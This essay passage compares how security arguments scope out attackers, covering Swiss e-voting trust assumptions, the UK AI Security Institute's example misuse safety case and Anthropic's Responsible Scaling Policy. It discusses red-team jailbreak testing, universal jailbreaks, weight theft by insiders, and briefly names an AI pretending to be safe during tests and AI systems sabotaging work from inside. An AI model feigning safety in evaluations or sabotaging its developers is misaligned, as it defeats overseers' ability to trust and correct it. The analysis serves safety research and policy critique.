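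These disputes were about evidence, since the researchers accepted the official attacker model and showed that the system did not meet it. The model also made their findings hard to dismiss. Intel and AMD could answer that physical attacks were out of scope, but Swiss Post's system was supposed to detect fraud even if three of the four trustees were dishonest.

Open Privacy Research Society's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* reports that Scytl soon confirmed the flaws and that Swiss Post suspended its system. In June 2019 the Federal Council, the national government, put off plans to make online voting a standard option. Open Privacy, where Lewis worked, says the government cited the researchers' findings. The Chancellery also mentions a consultation in which even parties generally in favour of online voting thought it was too early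 for this step. By mid-2019 Swiss Post and Geneva, which ran the only other system, had both withdrawn.

### Who examines the new system

The Chancellery called the earlier reviews ineffective because publishing the source code had led to the discovery of serious flaws that the certifiers had missed. Until then, the cantons or the system's operator had commissioned the certification, much as makers of payment terminals chose and paid their laboratories. The Chancellery now commissions most of the examinations, which cover the cryptography, the software, the infrastructure and resistance to intruders.

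Cantons must ensure that the source code, its documentation and known flaws are public. The Chancellery suggests publishing them about six months before the system is used. Anyone can download the material without registering, run the system at home and publish what they find, although the owner may ask them to wait before publishing. The examiners' reports must also be public. Confidential material can be exempt, but the authorities must first consider redacting or summarising it.

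Cantons must also offer rewards for useful reports about security. The body running the programme must tell each person who submits a report what it decided, and must publish the report, its assessment and any measures taken. The programme may exclude denial-of-service attacks and social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people.

Most of the criticism since then has again concerned whether the system fits the attacker model. In *Report on the Swiss Post e-Voting System*, Haines, Pereira and Teague (2022) found that clearer documents had exposed many old problems, and counted this as progress. After they and the Chancellery asked how the control components check an important encryption key, Swiss Post disclosed a flaw in the notice *Insufficient Signature Validation of the Election Public Key*. The attacker in the notice controls the voter's device, the server and one control component.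 The annex tells designers to treat all of these as hostile, so Swiss Post and its critics did not have to argue about whether such an attacker was realistic.

The examiners keep finding such problems. *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3* (Haines, 2024) describes newly found flaws that broke secrecy or integrity within the threat model, one of which had existed for several years.

### Disputing the printing office

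Disputes about the trust assumptions themselves are rarer. The best-documented one began during the redesign, when the Swiss Federal Chancellery asked academic experts what a printing office should be allowed to do. Encryption cannot hide the codes from whoever prints them, so the voter's check has to rely on the printing office. The old rules did not make clear whether the office should only decrypt and print, or could also generate some of the system's secrets.

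The second option would have been a loophole, because whatever a designer moves into a trusted part no longer needs independent checking. A designer could have made a weak system satisfy the rules by giving more work to the trusted printing office. Any assurance argument with a list of trusted parts can be exploited in the same way.

The 2022 ordinance closes most of the gap. The canton generates the secrets on its own premises, and a private printer may do only what is needed to prepare, pack and deliver the letters. If anyone loads votes into the set-up or printing machines, designers must no longer treat those machines as trusted. For *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, the Chancellery also hired Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland to inspect the printing offices, which tests a trust assumption that cryptography cannot test.

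Another dispute is about the four control components. Ford (2022), in *Auditing the Swiss Post E-voting System*, lists the limited use of divided trust and the independence of the control components and auditors among his architectural concerns. Invented figures show why independence matters. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of taking over each component separately, the chance of taking over all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If all four run the same software, and that software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that exposes them all, the chance of taking over all four rises to about one in 100.

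The Chancellery allows all four to run the same software. It plans to require software from different makers for some of them later, but that plan dates from 2020, so it was not a reply to Ford. The Chancellery has also committed to looking, with academics, for ways to rely on fewer trusted parts.

Because the lists are numbered, a reader can see how they changed after the public consultation. The consultation draft of the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance on Electronic Voting* (2021) allowed one auditor and one device to be trusted for secrecy. The final version treats all the auditors and devices as hostile. The draft already withdrew that trust from anyone with enough information to break secrecy, so the change is smaller than it looks. The Chancellery also added an assumption that the machines can exchange electronic certificates over trusted channels, and required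 staff to carry the certificates by hand. The explanatory report gives no reason for either change.

### Voters who do not check

The voter's check protects the ballot only if voters perform it. The lists omit this assumption, since they cover whether a participant is honest but not whether she is careful. The Chancellery writes in its explanatory report that the proofs work only if voters examine them and report doubts, and it suggests research on the extent of checking.

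If a virus changes ten votes and 30 per cent of voters compare their codes, the chance that nobody notices is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If only 5 per cent compare them, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 100 altered votes, it falls below 1 per cent even at that rate, so the assumption about how many voters compare their codes matters most in close or small ballots. Detection also depends on officials recognising a handful of complaints as a sign of fraud, and the rule on the voter's check does not prescribe how to interpret a wrong code.

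The Chancellery has responded in part. The last code must be particularly easy to check, and cantons must assess the risk that an attacker alters their instructions to stop people from checking. The assessment does not have to cover false information on social networks.

A critic who thinks this is too little has weaker rights than one who finds a bug. The duty to answer covers suggestions for improving the system, and it is unclear whether that includes objections to the ordinance's own assumptions. Critics could raise such objections in the 2021 public consultation, and the Chancellery published the opinions with a report on the results. Outside a consultation, a critic would have to persuade officials to reopen the rules, as opponents of the nuclear exclusion must.

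### One function and a small electorate

The Swiss method is easier to apply to voting than it would be elsewhere. The system only has to carry a choice from a voter to a count, and its designers can name every part that handles the vote. Detecting tampering is often enough, because a voter who sees a wrong code can still vote by post. An AI model that answers any question has no such short list of parts, and detecting a harmful answer after the user has read it may not help.

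Online voting may cover at most 30 per cent of a canton's voters and 10 per cent of the national electorate, not counting citizens abroad and some voters with disabilities. Before the redesign, the share of resident voters with access peaked at just under 2.5 per cent, in February 2019. The Chancellery estimated that the first stage of the redesign would cost the federal government about CHF 1.25 million and the cantons up to CHF 1.5 million.

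Even for this one function, publishing the documents does not guarantee that someone reads everything. Three recent releases contained more than 100,000 lines of changes, and Haines and Pereira (2026), in *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2*, examined only the changes that seemed important. They found that the software's quality was still improving.

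## The UK AI Security Institute's example safety case: novices only

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. Several of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The example assumes that the attacker is one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This attacker is much weaker than the one that designers of the Swiss voting system must assume, who already controls the server, the voters' computers and most of the other parts.

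### Red team, uplift model, threshold

The developer offers the assistant over the internet. Its tests have shown that the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that the assistant is too weak to be dangerous. It has to show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold T, which it might measure in expected deaths or dollars a year. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters requests and answers, checks users' identities, bans accounts and pays people who report jailbreaks.

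The argument starts with a red team, people whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get as many answered as possible, in any order. This gives the developer a curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester got answered in a given time. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them but lets them keep the account, so that they don't lose time for finding jailbreaks. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a second red team estimates.

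The uplift model assumes that safeguards work by using up an attacker's time, and it converts that time into an estimate of risk. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they keep trying, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success causes.

Suppose ten novices try each year and each success causes $1 billion in damage. Eight give up after two months and two keep going for a year. Safeguards take up half of their time, so a year's work achieves only what six months would without them.

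| | Chance of success after two months | Chance of success after a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | $28 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | $280 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.3% | 4% | $104 million |

The assistant with safeguards adds $76 million a year. If T is $100 million, the developer may release it.

The red team keeps working after release, and the developer has a month to fix any problem that would push the risk above T, or else restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that works on every request. In their example the risk takes three months to reach T, so a one-month deadline is short enough. This covers an important kind of outsider, the skilled person who means no harm but publishes a jailbreak, which has the same effect as the published instructions for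 the hotel safe.

The model does not cover skilled people who intend harm themselves. If one expert team also tries each year, and the assistant raises its chance of success from 5 to 20 per cent, that adds $150 million a year. This alone exceeds the threshold, but the developer's calculation would still give $76 million.

### Two versions of one claim

Clymer and colleagues state their argument twice, in outline in the summary and in full later. In the outline, claim C1 is that the assistant cannot pose the relevant kind of risk "aside from helping novice actors" along one pathway, Y. A pathway is a specific route to harm, such as writing a computer virus. In the full version, C1 is that the assistant can push the risk above the threshold only through pathway Y, with no mention of novices.

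An expert team that uses pathway Y would refute the outline's C1 but not the full version's. C2 in the full version therefore has to cover that team, because it says that the assistant will not push the risk through pathway Y above the threshold. But the claims under C2 compare the red team only with novices, and the uplift model counts only novices' attempts, so C2 does not follow from them. The outline is more consistent but needs a much bolder C1. A developer who copies the structure should use the outline's wording, because it at least shows reviewers the limit on attackers.

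The outline lists claims without evidence. In the full version, the evidence for C1 is an expert assessment of tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities. To support the outline's wording, those tests would have to show that skilled people gain little from the assistant. A trial with novices could not show this, because experts may gain more. They know what to ask and are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

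### Who counts as a novice

Clymer and colleagues define a novice, in a table of vocabulary, as an attacker who is alone, inexperienced and fairly poor. Two friends with $20,000 each fall outside this definition. They add that a novice is "equivalently" a lone wolf, but a trained microbiologist who acts alone is also a lone wolf.

Another entry defines a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts therefore cannot make a "misuse attempt", so the uplift model excludes them before anyone has estimated a number. These definitions work like context elements in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram, in that evidence cannot refute them.

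The definition also leaves out skill with AI. A professional jailbreaker who knows no biology counts as a novice in a safety case about biological weapons. Clymer and colleagues claim that red team members are more competent "on average" than individual novices, but a few people could be much more capable than the average. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by six separate attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The definition of a novice covers knowledge, money and, by requiring an individual, organisation. The uplift model adds time, but neither covers technical sophistication or infrastructure, such as a laboratory. Zhang wants developers to fix all six before they run their evaluations, much as medical researchers publish an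 analysis plan before a trial.

### Attackers dismissed lower down

Clymer and colleagues exclude other attackers in single lines of evidence near the bottom of the full argument.

| Attacker left out | Where | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, groups and people with $30,000 or more | Summary version of C1, and the definitions | None |
| Anyone who can cause the harm within two weeks | Definition of an attempt, and an assumption of the uplift model | Novices need longer |
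| Anyone who benefits from more than three answers a day | Evidence that the tested safeguards match the real ones | Experts judge that novices do not |
| People who tamper with the training data | Evidence that the assistant behaves normally in tests | No plausible motive |
| The assistant itself, pretending to be safe during tests | Same | Unlikely goals, and too little ability to keep up the pretence |
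| Outsiders who remove the safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards stay in place | Unlikely to have both the motive and the ability |
| The developer's own staff | Nowhere | None |

The safety case excludes people who tamper with training data on the grounds that none of them is "plausibly motivated to assist novices in developing pathogens". But someone who plants a hidden weakness may want to use it himself, in which case he does not need to care about novices. The Common Criteria points leave out motivation, whereas this safety case removes an attacker completely on a judgement about motive alone.

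Clymer and colleagues describe their safety case as independent of any particular threat, and use letters for the class of risk and the pathway. Yet the line about motive mentions "pathogens", and the uplift model counts attempts at "PPP synthesis", which probably refers to potential pandemic pathogens. A motive that is implausible for pathogens may be plausible for a criminal gang that sells hacking tools to beginners, for instance. A developer who adapts the example to cyberattacks would need to reconsider that line.

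The line about outsiders is doubtful for a different reason. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the filters, identity checks and bans, so he would not have to remove them from the developer's service. RAND defined its operational capacity categories because some groups can carry out such thefts. The line also doesn't cover insiders, and the other evidence for this claim is the developer's commitment to its procedures.

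### Assumptions that may be false

The Common Criteria allow a vendor to make assumptions only about a product's surroundings. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false", but add that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing inputs so that any error overstates the risk.

One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. A vendor could not assume this under the Common Criteria, because it is a statement about the product. Other assumptions are about attackers, for example that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that each attempt is independent, which rules out novices who learn from one another.

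The comparison is partly unfair to Clymer and colleagues. A Common Criteria evaluator takes the vendor's assumptions as given, but in the example safety case the developer must show that the six assumptions are conservative, and a reviewer may disagree. Clymer and colleagues also admit that some of the assumptions are false, which makes their safety case more candid than most of the security targets and white papers in the earlier cases. Its weakness is that the only evidence they offer is, again, expert assessment.

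The invented figures show how hard this assessment could be. Suppose ten more novices try because of the assistant, raising the number of attempts from ten a year to 20. The expected damage with safeguards rises to $208 million, $180 million more than without the assistant. A cautious developer who enters 20 attempts into the model gets an increase of only $152 million, because the model also uses 20 attempts for the case without the assistant. The developer would have to enter about 24 to avoid understating the risk, and would have no reason to choose that number without knowing how many more people will try because of the assistant.

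### Threat actors in two earlier formats

Buhl and colleagues list what belongs in the scope of an AI safety case: the system and its safeguards, how the developer will deploy it, the changes that would require a new safety case, time limits, assumptions, and out-of-scope uses. Threat actors do not have their own entry. The closest item is a footnote on the context of use, which includes who can access the model. In their sketch, that is anyone with a free online account.

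A developer following this list could record the limit to novices as an assumption, but the list includes no reminder to do so. The out-of-scope example, medical diagnosis, is a use by people who probably mean well. The example of an assumption, that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, is about the system itself and breaks the Common Criteria rule more clearly than anything in the uplift model.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is much more explicit. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides the risk from known kinds of attack into risk models, each combining a threat actor, a method and a target. In one risk model, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

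The threat actor comes from a list of seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. Goemans and colleagues describe most tiers by skill, time and money, with up to $1,000 for a novice and $10 million to $1 billion for the top tier. They do not define the fifth, the cybersecurity expert. A reader can at least see which tiers a developer has assessed, and the developer must justify its selection in a separate claim. The template also marks as out of scope the claims it does not try to support, and it has a place for defeaters. One is that governments keep some attack methods secret. Another is that states may have better data for improving the model than the evaluators do.

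The template still focuses on weak attackers. It requires a developer to evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, on the assumption that a system that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. But Goemans and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could get more from the system by building it into an automated agent than by typing questions. The system could therefore be nearly useless to a data analyst but useful to a professional attacker.

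Goemans and colleagues also define uplift as raising an attacker to the level of a higher tier. A well-resourced nation state is already in the top tier, so under this definition it can never receive uplift, even if the system lets it attack ten times as many targets. They acknowledge part of this problem and call for research on larger and more frequent attacks.

### What a reviewer could contest

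A reviewer of the Clymer safety case could challenge the summary's version of C1 with a single well-run trial in which experts did much better with the assistant than without it. She could question the red team's pay, skills or independence, because the argument includes a specific claim about each. She could also change the inputs of the uplift model, which has an interactive version online. With different inputs, the model could represent an expert team, provided the developer hired red teamers at least as capable as that team and widened the definition of an attempt.

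She would have more trouble with the expert assessments, on which seven items of evidence depend. One of the seven uses expert judgement to support the claim that experts have estimated the model's inputs conservatively. Buhl and colleagues suggest a better practice in their sketch, where the developer reports the method, the experts' names and the results. With that information, a reviewer could find out whether anyone had asked the experts about skilled attackers.

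The safety case limits attackers to novices in its definitions and gives no reason for the limit, so a reader has no claim or argument to dispute. Clymer and colleagues may have thought that skilled people gain too little from the assistant to matter, that safeguards could not stop them, or that one kind of attacker was enough for an example. They also do not say who should deal with the excluded attackers. They mention measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure, but only as an alternative way of reducing risk that they leave out of scope. A government that relied on such a safety case would have to work out for itself that it was responsible for dealing with expert teams.

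### The defence of a simple example

Clymer and colleagues present their work as one path among several. They call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They warn that overly conservative evaluations "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden companies unnecessarily. They say their approach suits harms that take many requests over days or weeks, and leave faster harms as an open question. The AI Security Institute's post about the paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, adds that other developers may need to account for different threat models.

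This is a good defence of the arithmetic. Anyone can replace a toy model's numbers, and the example links test results to a release decision, which a list of test scores does not do. It is a weaker defence of the limit on attackers, because a developer can copy the structure and definitions without noticing that they include the limit. Adding the word "novices" to the main claim would have prevented this and kept the example just as simple.

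Events also suggest that a safety case should give a reason for considering only novices. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which includes a minimum standard for safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that lone actors have used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups have used them to assist in combat, and nation states have used them to conduct cyberattacks. These cases show that skilled attackers use AI models, so a developer can't exclude such attackers merely by assuming they have no interest in the product. The cases don't prove that models have made skilled attackers much more dangerous on any particular pathway.

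### The debate in 2026

The Institute does not appear to have published a second misuse safety case that covers more capable attackers. The closest successor is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by safety engineers and a lawyer at the University of York. They criticise AI safety cases, including the cyber template, for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They want the argument to follow the system from design to retirement, as safety cases do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They also object that the template offers evidence for its claim about new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the two.

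Feakins and colleagues ask who decides which hazards a safety case must include, a question that neither the example safety case nor the cyber template answers. They note that in established industries, a named risk owner must decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. If the example safety case followed this practice, someone at the company would have to explicitly accept the risk from expert teams.

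Their own example is less helpful about attackers. It is a Goal Structuring Notation diagram whose argument covers two hazardous events, "CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and "Deceptive Alignment", in which a model hides its real aims. The first is something a model can do, and the diagram doesn't specify who would use it. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, which may explain why a method designed for accidents has no obvious place for an attacker. Developers' reports have had to make a place for attackers because they describe real products that people try to misuse.

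## Anthropic's safeguards: which attackers are named as out of scope

Unlike Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a list of attackers it did not claim to stop and gave reasons. The list was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, which it has revised eight times since September 2023. By July 2026, Anthropic had removed the list and described attackers differently in the policy.

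### Protections against people with basic training

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promises stronger protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when tests cannot show that it is safely below one. The most important threshold here is CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic compares what these people could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. They are somewhat stronger than the novice in the Clymer safety case.

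A model at this threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which consist of two standards. The deployment standard concerns people who misuse the model through Anthropic's products, and the security standard concerns people who try to steal its weights, or learned parameters.

Anthropic first applied both standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures. To prevent misuse, the company focused on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past all the safeguards. It trained classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block harmful ones as they appear. It also monitors traffic afterwards, pays people who report jailbreaks, and tries to block new ones within days or weeks.

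This focus is based on advice from biosecurity experts, who said that making such weapons takes a long time and that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore does not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. This approach is sensible when the attacker is a beginner, who needs help with almost every step. A trained chemist stuck at one step may need only one good answer, though probably a harder one than a formula.

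Two other limits are less conspicuous. Anthropic states in a footnote that the classifiers initially cover only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Someone who wanted help with a chemical weapon would still have met the model's training to refuse, but not the new classifiers. The other limit is the word "realistic" in Anthropic's requirement for tests showing that attackers with "realistic" access and resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The deployment standard has no list of excluded attackers, so whoever decides what is realistic also decides which attackers the tests represent.

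Anthropic withheld the details of the threats it had prioritised, to avoid encouraging attempts, but said publicly what kind of attacker it had in mind. It listed the number of potential attackers among its uncertainties and did not estimate it. A critic would need an estimate to judge how much the safeguards matter.

### Seven kinds of thief

The security standard is much more explicit. Anthropic claims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its model weights, and it sorts attackers into those in scope and those out of scope.

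| Who might steal the weights | In scope? | Anthropic's reason for an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists and corporate espionage teams | Yes | |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | |
| Insiders who have that access or can request it | No | Few people could do it, and a jailbreak is a likelier route to harm |
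| Insiders whom a state has compromised | No | The same |
| State-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No | The model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to develop new attacks from undisclosed flaws | No | The same |

Anthropic excluded states on the grounds that the system gives them no real advantage, and it undertook to test that claim. When it adopts ASL-3 for a model, it must show that the model is well below the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic defined substantial help as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class, state-backed team. It expected such a model to need the protections of ASL-4. The exclusion would therefore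 end when the tests stopped supporting it. Neither NSA's assumption about cooperative users nor AMD's exclusion of physical attacks had a similar condition.

The condition covers only part of the danger, because a state might steal a model for purposes other than weapons, such as helping its own AI companies, and then lose control of the copy. Anthropic does not name the ten or so non-state groups, which also makes them hard to discuss.

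Anthropic describes the same standard less precisely elsewhere. The activation report puts "nation-state attackers" out of scope without repeating that untargeted state attacks are in scope, though an entry in the other list and an appendix make this clear. The announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says that Anthropic's security controls primarily target "sophisticated non-state actors", a label that would also fit the ten groups the policy leaves out.

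### A footnote about insiders

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly named only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" as out of scope, such as an employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. On that date, eight days before it released Opus 4, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has or can request access to systems that process model weights, and a basic insider has no such access, permanent or temporary. A junior engineer who can request temporary access is therefore sophisticated, while a skilled hacker without such access is basic. The definition is in a footnote to "internal employees" in the list of attackers who are in scope, so a reader who skipped the footnote would conclude that Anthropic claimed to be highly protected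 against its own staff.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worries mainly that large numbers of people could use an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that the relatively few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The security standard also applies to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. For these, Anthropic wrote that the danger generally comes from AI systems that sabotage its work from inside, which does not depend on theft.

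The argument about weapons ranks the routes reasonably but understates what a single theft could do. An employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model that Anthropic could not recall, whereas it can block a jailbreak once it learns of it. Anthropic's own activation report describes stolen weights as a source of the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model. The argument about automated research is weaker still, because if theft hardly matters for such models, it is unclear why the policy requires a standard against it.

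On 23 May, the day after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements a week before announcing that it had met them. He pointed readers to Anthropic's update page, where the company had posted a comparison of the old and new texts, and gave it credit for doing so. Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote in that update log.

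Greenblatt doubted that the exclusion was minor, because outsiders could not tell what fraction of the staff had the relevant access and Anthropic had not explained what it meant by a system that processes weights. He also argued that the exclusion undermines the claims about attackers who remain in scope. Criminal groups commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that is poorly protected against misuse of that access would struggle to protect itself against those groups.

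This is his best point, although Anthropic's other measures partly answer it. Anyone who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. These controls hinder insiders who are out of scope as well as hackers with an insider's password. Anthropic therefore still had protections against its own staff, but it no longer claimed to be highly protected against those closest to the weights.

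Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic changed the rule because its measures did not meet the old one. The timing fits this explanation but does not establish it, and he listed several ways the company could have complied. The changelog and the update log give Anthropic's reasons for thinking the exclusion acceptable, but not its reasons for making the change that week or the number of employees covered. Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to weaker security at the weapons threshold. He objected mainly because of automated AI research, where a thief could use the model to speed up the development of other, less carefully developed systems.

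### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

The footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025. Anthropic's customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are in those companies' data centres. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams and that these three companies might have such teams. A team could walk up to the machines if a senior executive ordered it. He thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty. Physical access also makes it hard for confidential computing chips to protect customers from the owner of the building.

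Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including the cloud. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May change addressed the concern. Another commenter, posting as Holden and referring to "our RSP", said the threat was out of scope. On his reading, a cloud company's staff with access to the machines are insiders, and executives who could order a theft are sophisticated insiders.

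Habryka's reading fits the text better. Anthropic attached the definition to "internal employees" and covered partners' data centres in a separate requirement to document how models there meet the same criteria. Habryka reported that he had asked between five and fifteen people, and none took "insider" to include the staff of a data centre company. Holden's reading has some support too, since the footnote defines insiders by their access and does not mention an employer. He also found a definition by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to favour his reading.

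The number of excluded people depends heavily on the definition. Habryka had imagined 50 to 100 and estimated that Holden's version came to 2,000 or 3,000. If each person with access had a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.08 per cent with 75 people and about 2.5 per cent with 2,500. Holden disputed the larger figure and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

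The test in the footnote is access to systems that process the weights, which is broader than authorised access to the weights. When Habryka pointed this out on the forum LessWrong, Holden answered that he had been thinking of authorised access and was "not sure (even after asking around)" why the policy used the other wording. A scope statement is inadequate if someone defending it cannot explain it, even if the company's security is good.

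Neither man thought such a theft likely. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent, and did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. Holden saw no appreciable increase in the risk that worried him, which came mainly from individuals and small groups of terrorists. They disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decides what unintentionally ambiguous passages in it mean, and the company aims to clarify them in the next update. Anthropic could therefore decide that it had complied, and a critic could only argue that the wording was misleading. Holden said he would press for clarification.

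### From a list of attackers to a table of thresholds

The next update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main justification was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all leading developers. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead.

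Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version available, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and ties both to four thresholds.

| Threshold | Attackers whom the industry recommendation covers | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Individual users and relatively small teams | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
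| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Threat actors in general, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and send policymakers recommendations for detection and response |
| AI systems that could commit serious sabotage | The AI system itself | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research in key fields | Any user or team, including those backed by top-tier states, and all insiders | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports |

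The table covers more attackers than the old list did. The AI system now has its own row, and at the highest threshold Anthropic wants developers to restrain malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". But the attackers appear in the column of recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons, though it doesn't guarantee this, and it states no such expectation for novel weapons.

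The gap between the two columns is largest in the novel weapons row, where the attacker is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic recommends defences that such a team could not reliably get past, which would probably require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections it designed against people with basic training and thieves without a state's full resources. It would leave part of the remaining work to governments and give them recommendations on early detection and response. This transfer is clearer than the Atomic Energy Commission's appeal to the armed forces because governments would at least receive a document, though they have not necessarily agreed to act on it.

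Anthropic covers insiders less explicitly in the new text than in the old one. For known weapons, it recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft", and it names insiders only at the automated research threshold. There it refers to "employees and other insiders", which suggests that the word covers more than its own staff, but it does not say whether a cloud company's executives are included. Anthropic also adds an exclusion that would matter to those executives. If a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, companies under it would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

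Anthropic explains in an appendix that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", so it now prefers to specify what argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should address. This is a sound principle, since controls go out of date quickly and a commitment about attackers is more informative than a list of controls. But the old list of attackers followed the same principle, and Anthropic could have kept it beside the new table. Readers of version 3.4 can find the ASL-3 protections in the company's plan, but they have to go back to documents from 2025 to learn which attackers those protections exclude.

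### The well-funded team with a known weapon

Suppose a group with several million dollars and a dozen trained scientists wants to make a weapon that others have made before. It fits neither of the first two rows of the table, because its members have more than the basic backgrounds described in the first row and the weapon is not novel, as the second row requires. The recommendation in the first row might still cover the group if a dozen people count as a "relatively small" team. No recommendation explicitly covers a larger group until the automated research threshold, where Anthropic refers to any "user or team of users".

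The old policy covered such attackers more clearly, at least when they worked for a state. Under CBRN-4, a model could reach the threshold by "substantially accelerating existing processes" for a moderately resourced state programme, even if it contributed nothing new. To reach the threshold in version 3.4, a model has to replace the scarce specialists whose absence now prevents a well-resourced team from developing a novel weapon that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic revised this threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The narrower definition leaves more attackers below the threshold, though there is a good case for giving the worst outcomes a separate one.

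The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published with the model in June 2026, gives a real example of this gap. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Both can be true because a model can save experts a great deal of work without replacing the world's leading specialists. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, also treats the two thresholds separately.

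The finding that a model is below the novel weapons threshold therefore gives little reassurance about the team in the middle. The classifiers check its requests like anyone else's, but it is unclear whether they would stop it. Anthropic's tests in 2025 showed that experts need considerable effort to find a universal jailbreak, and a group with several million dollars can hire experts. A useful test would use attackers with that kind of budget and enough scientific training to recognise a good answer.

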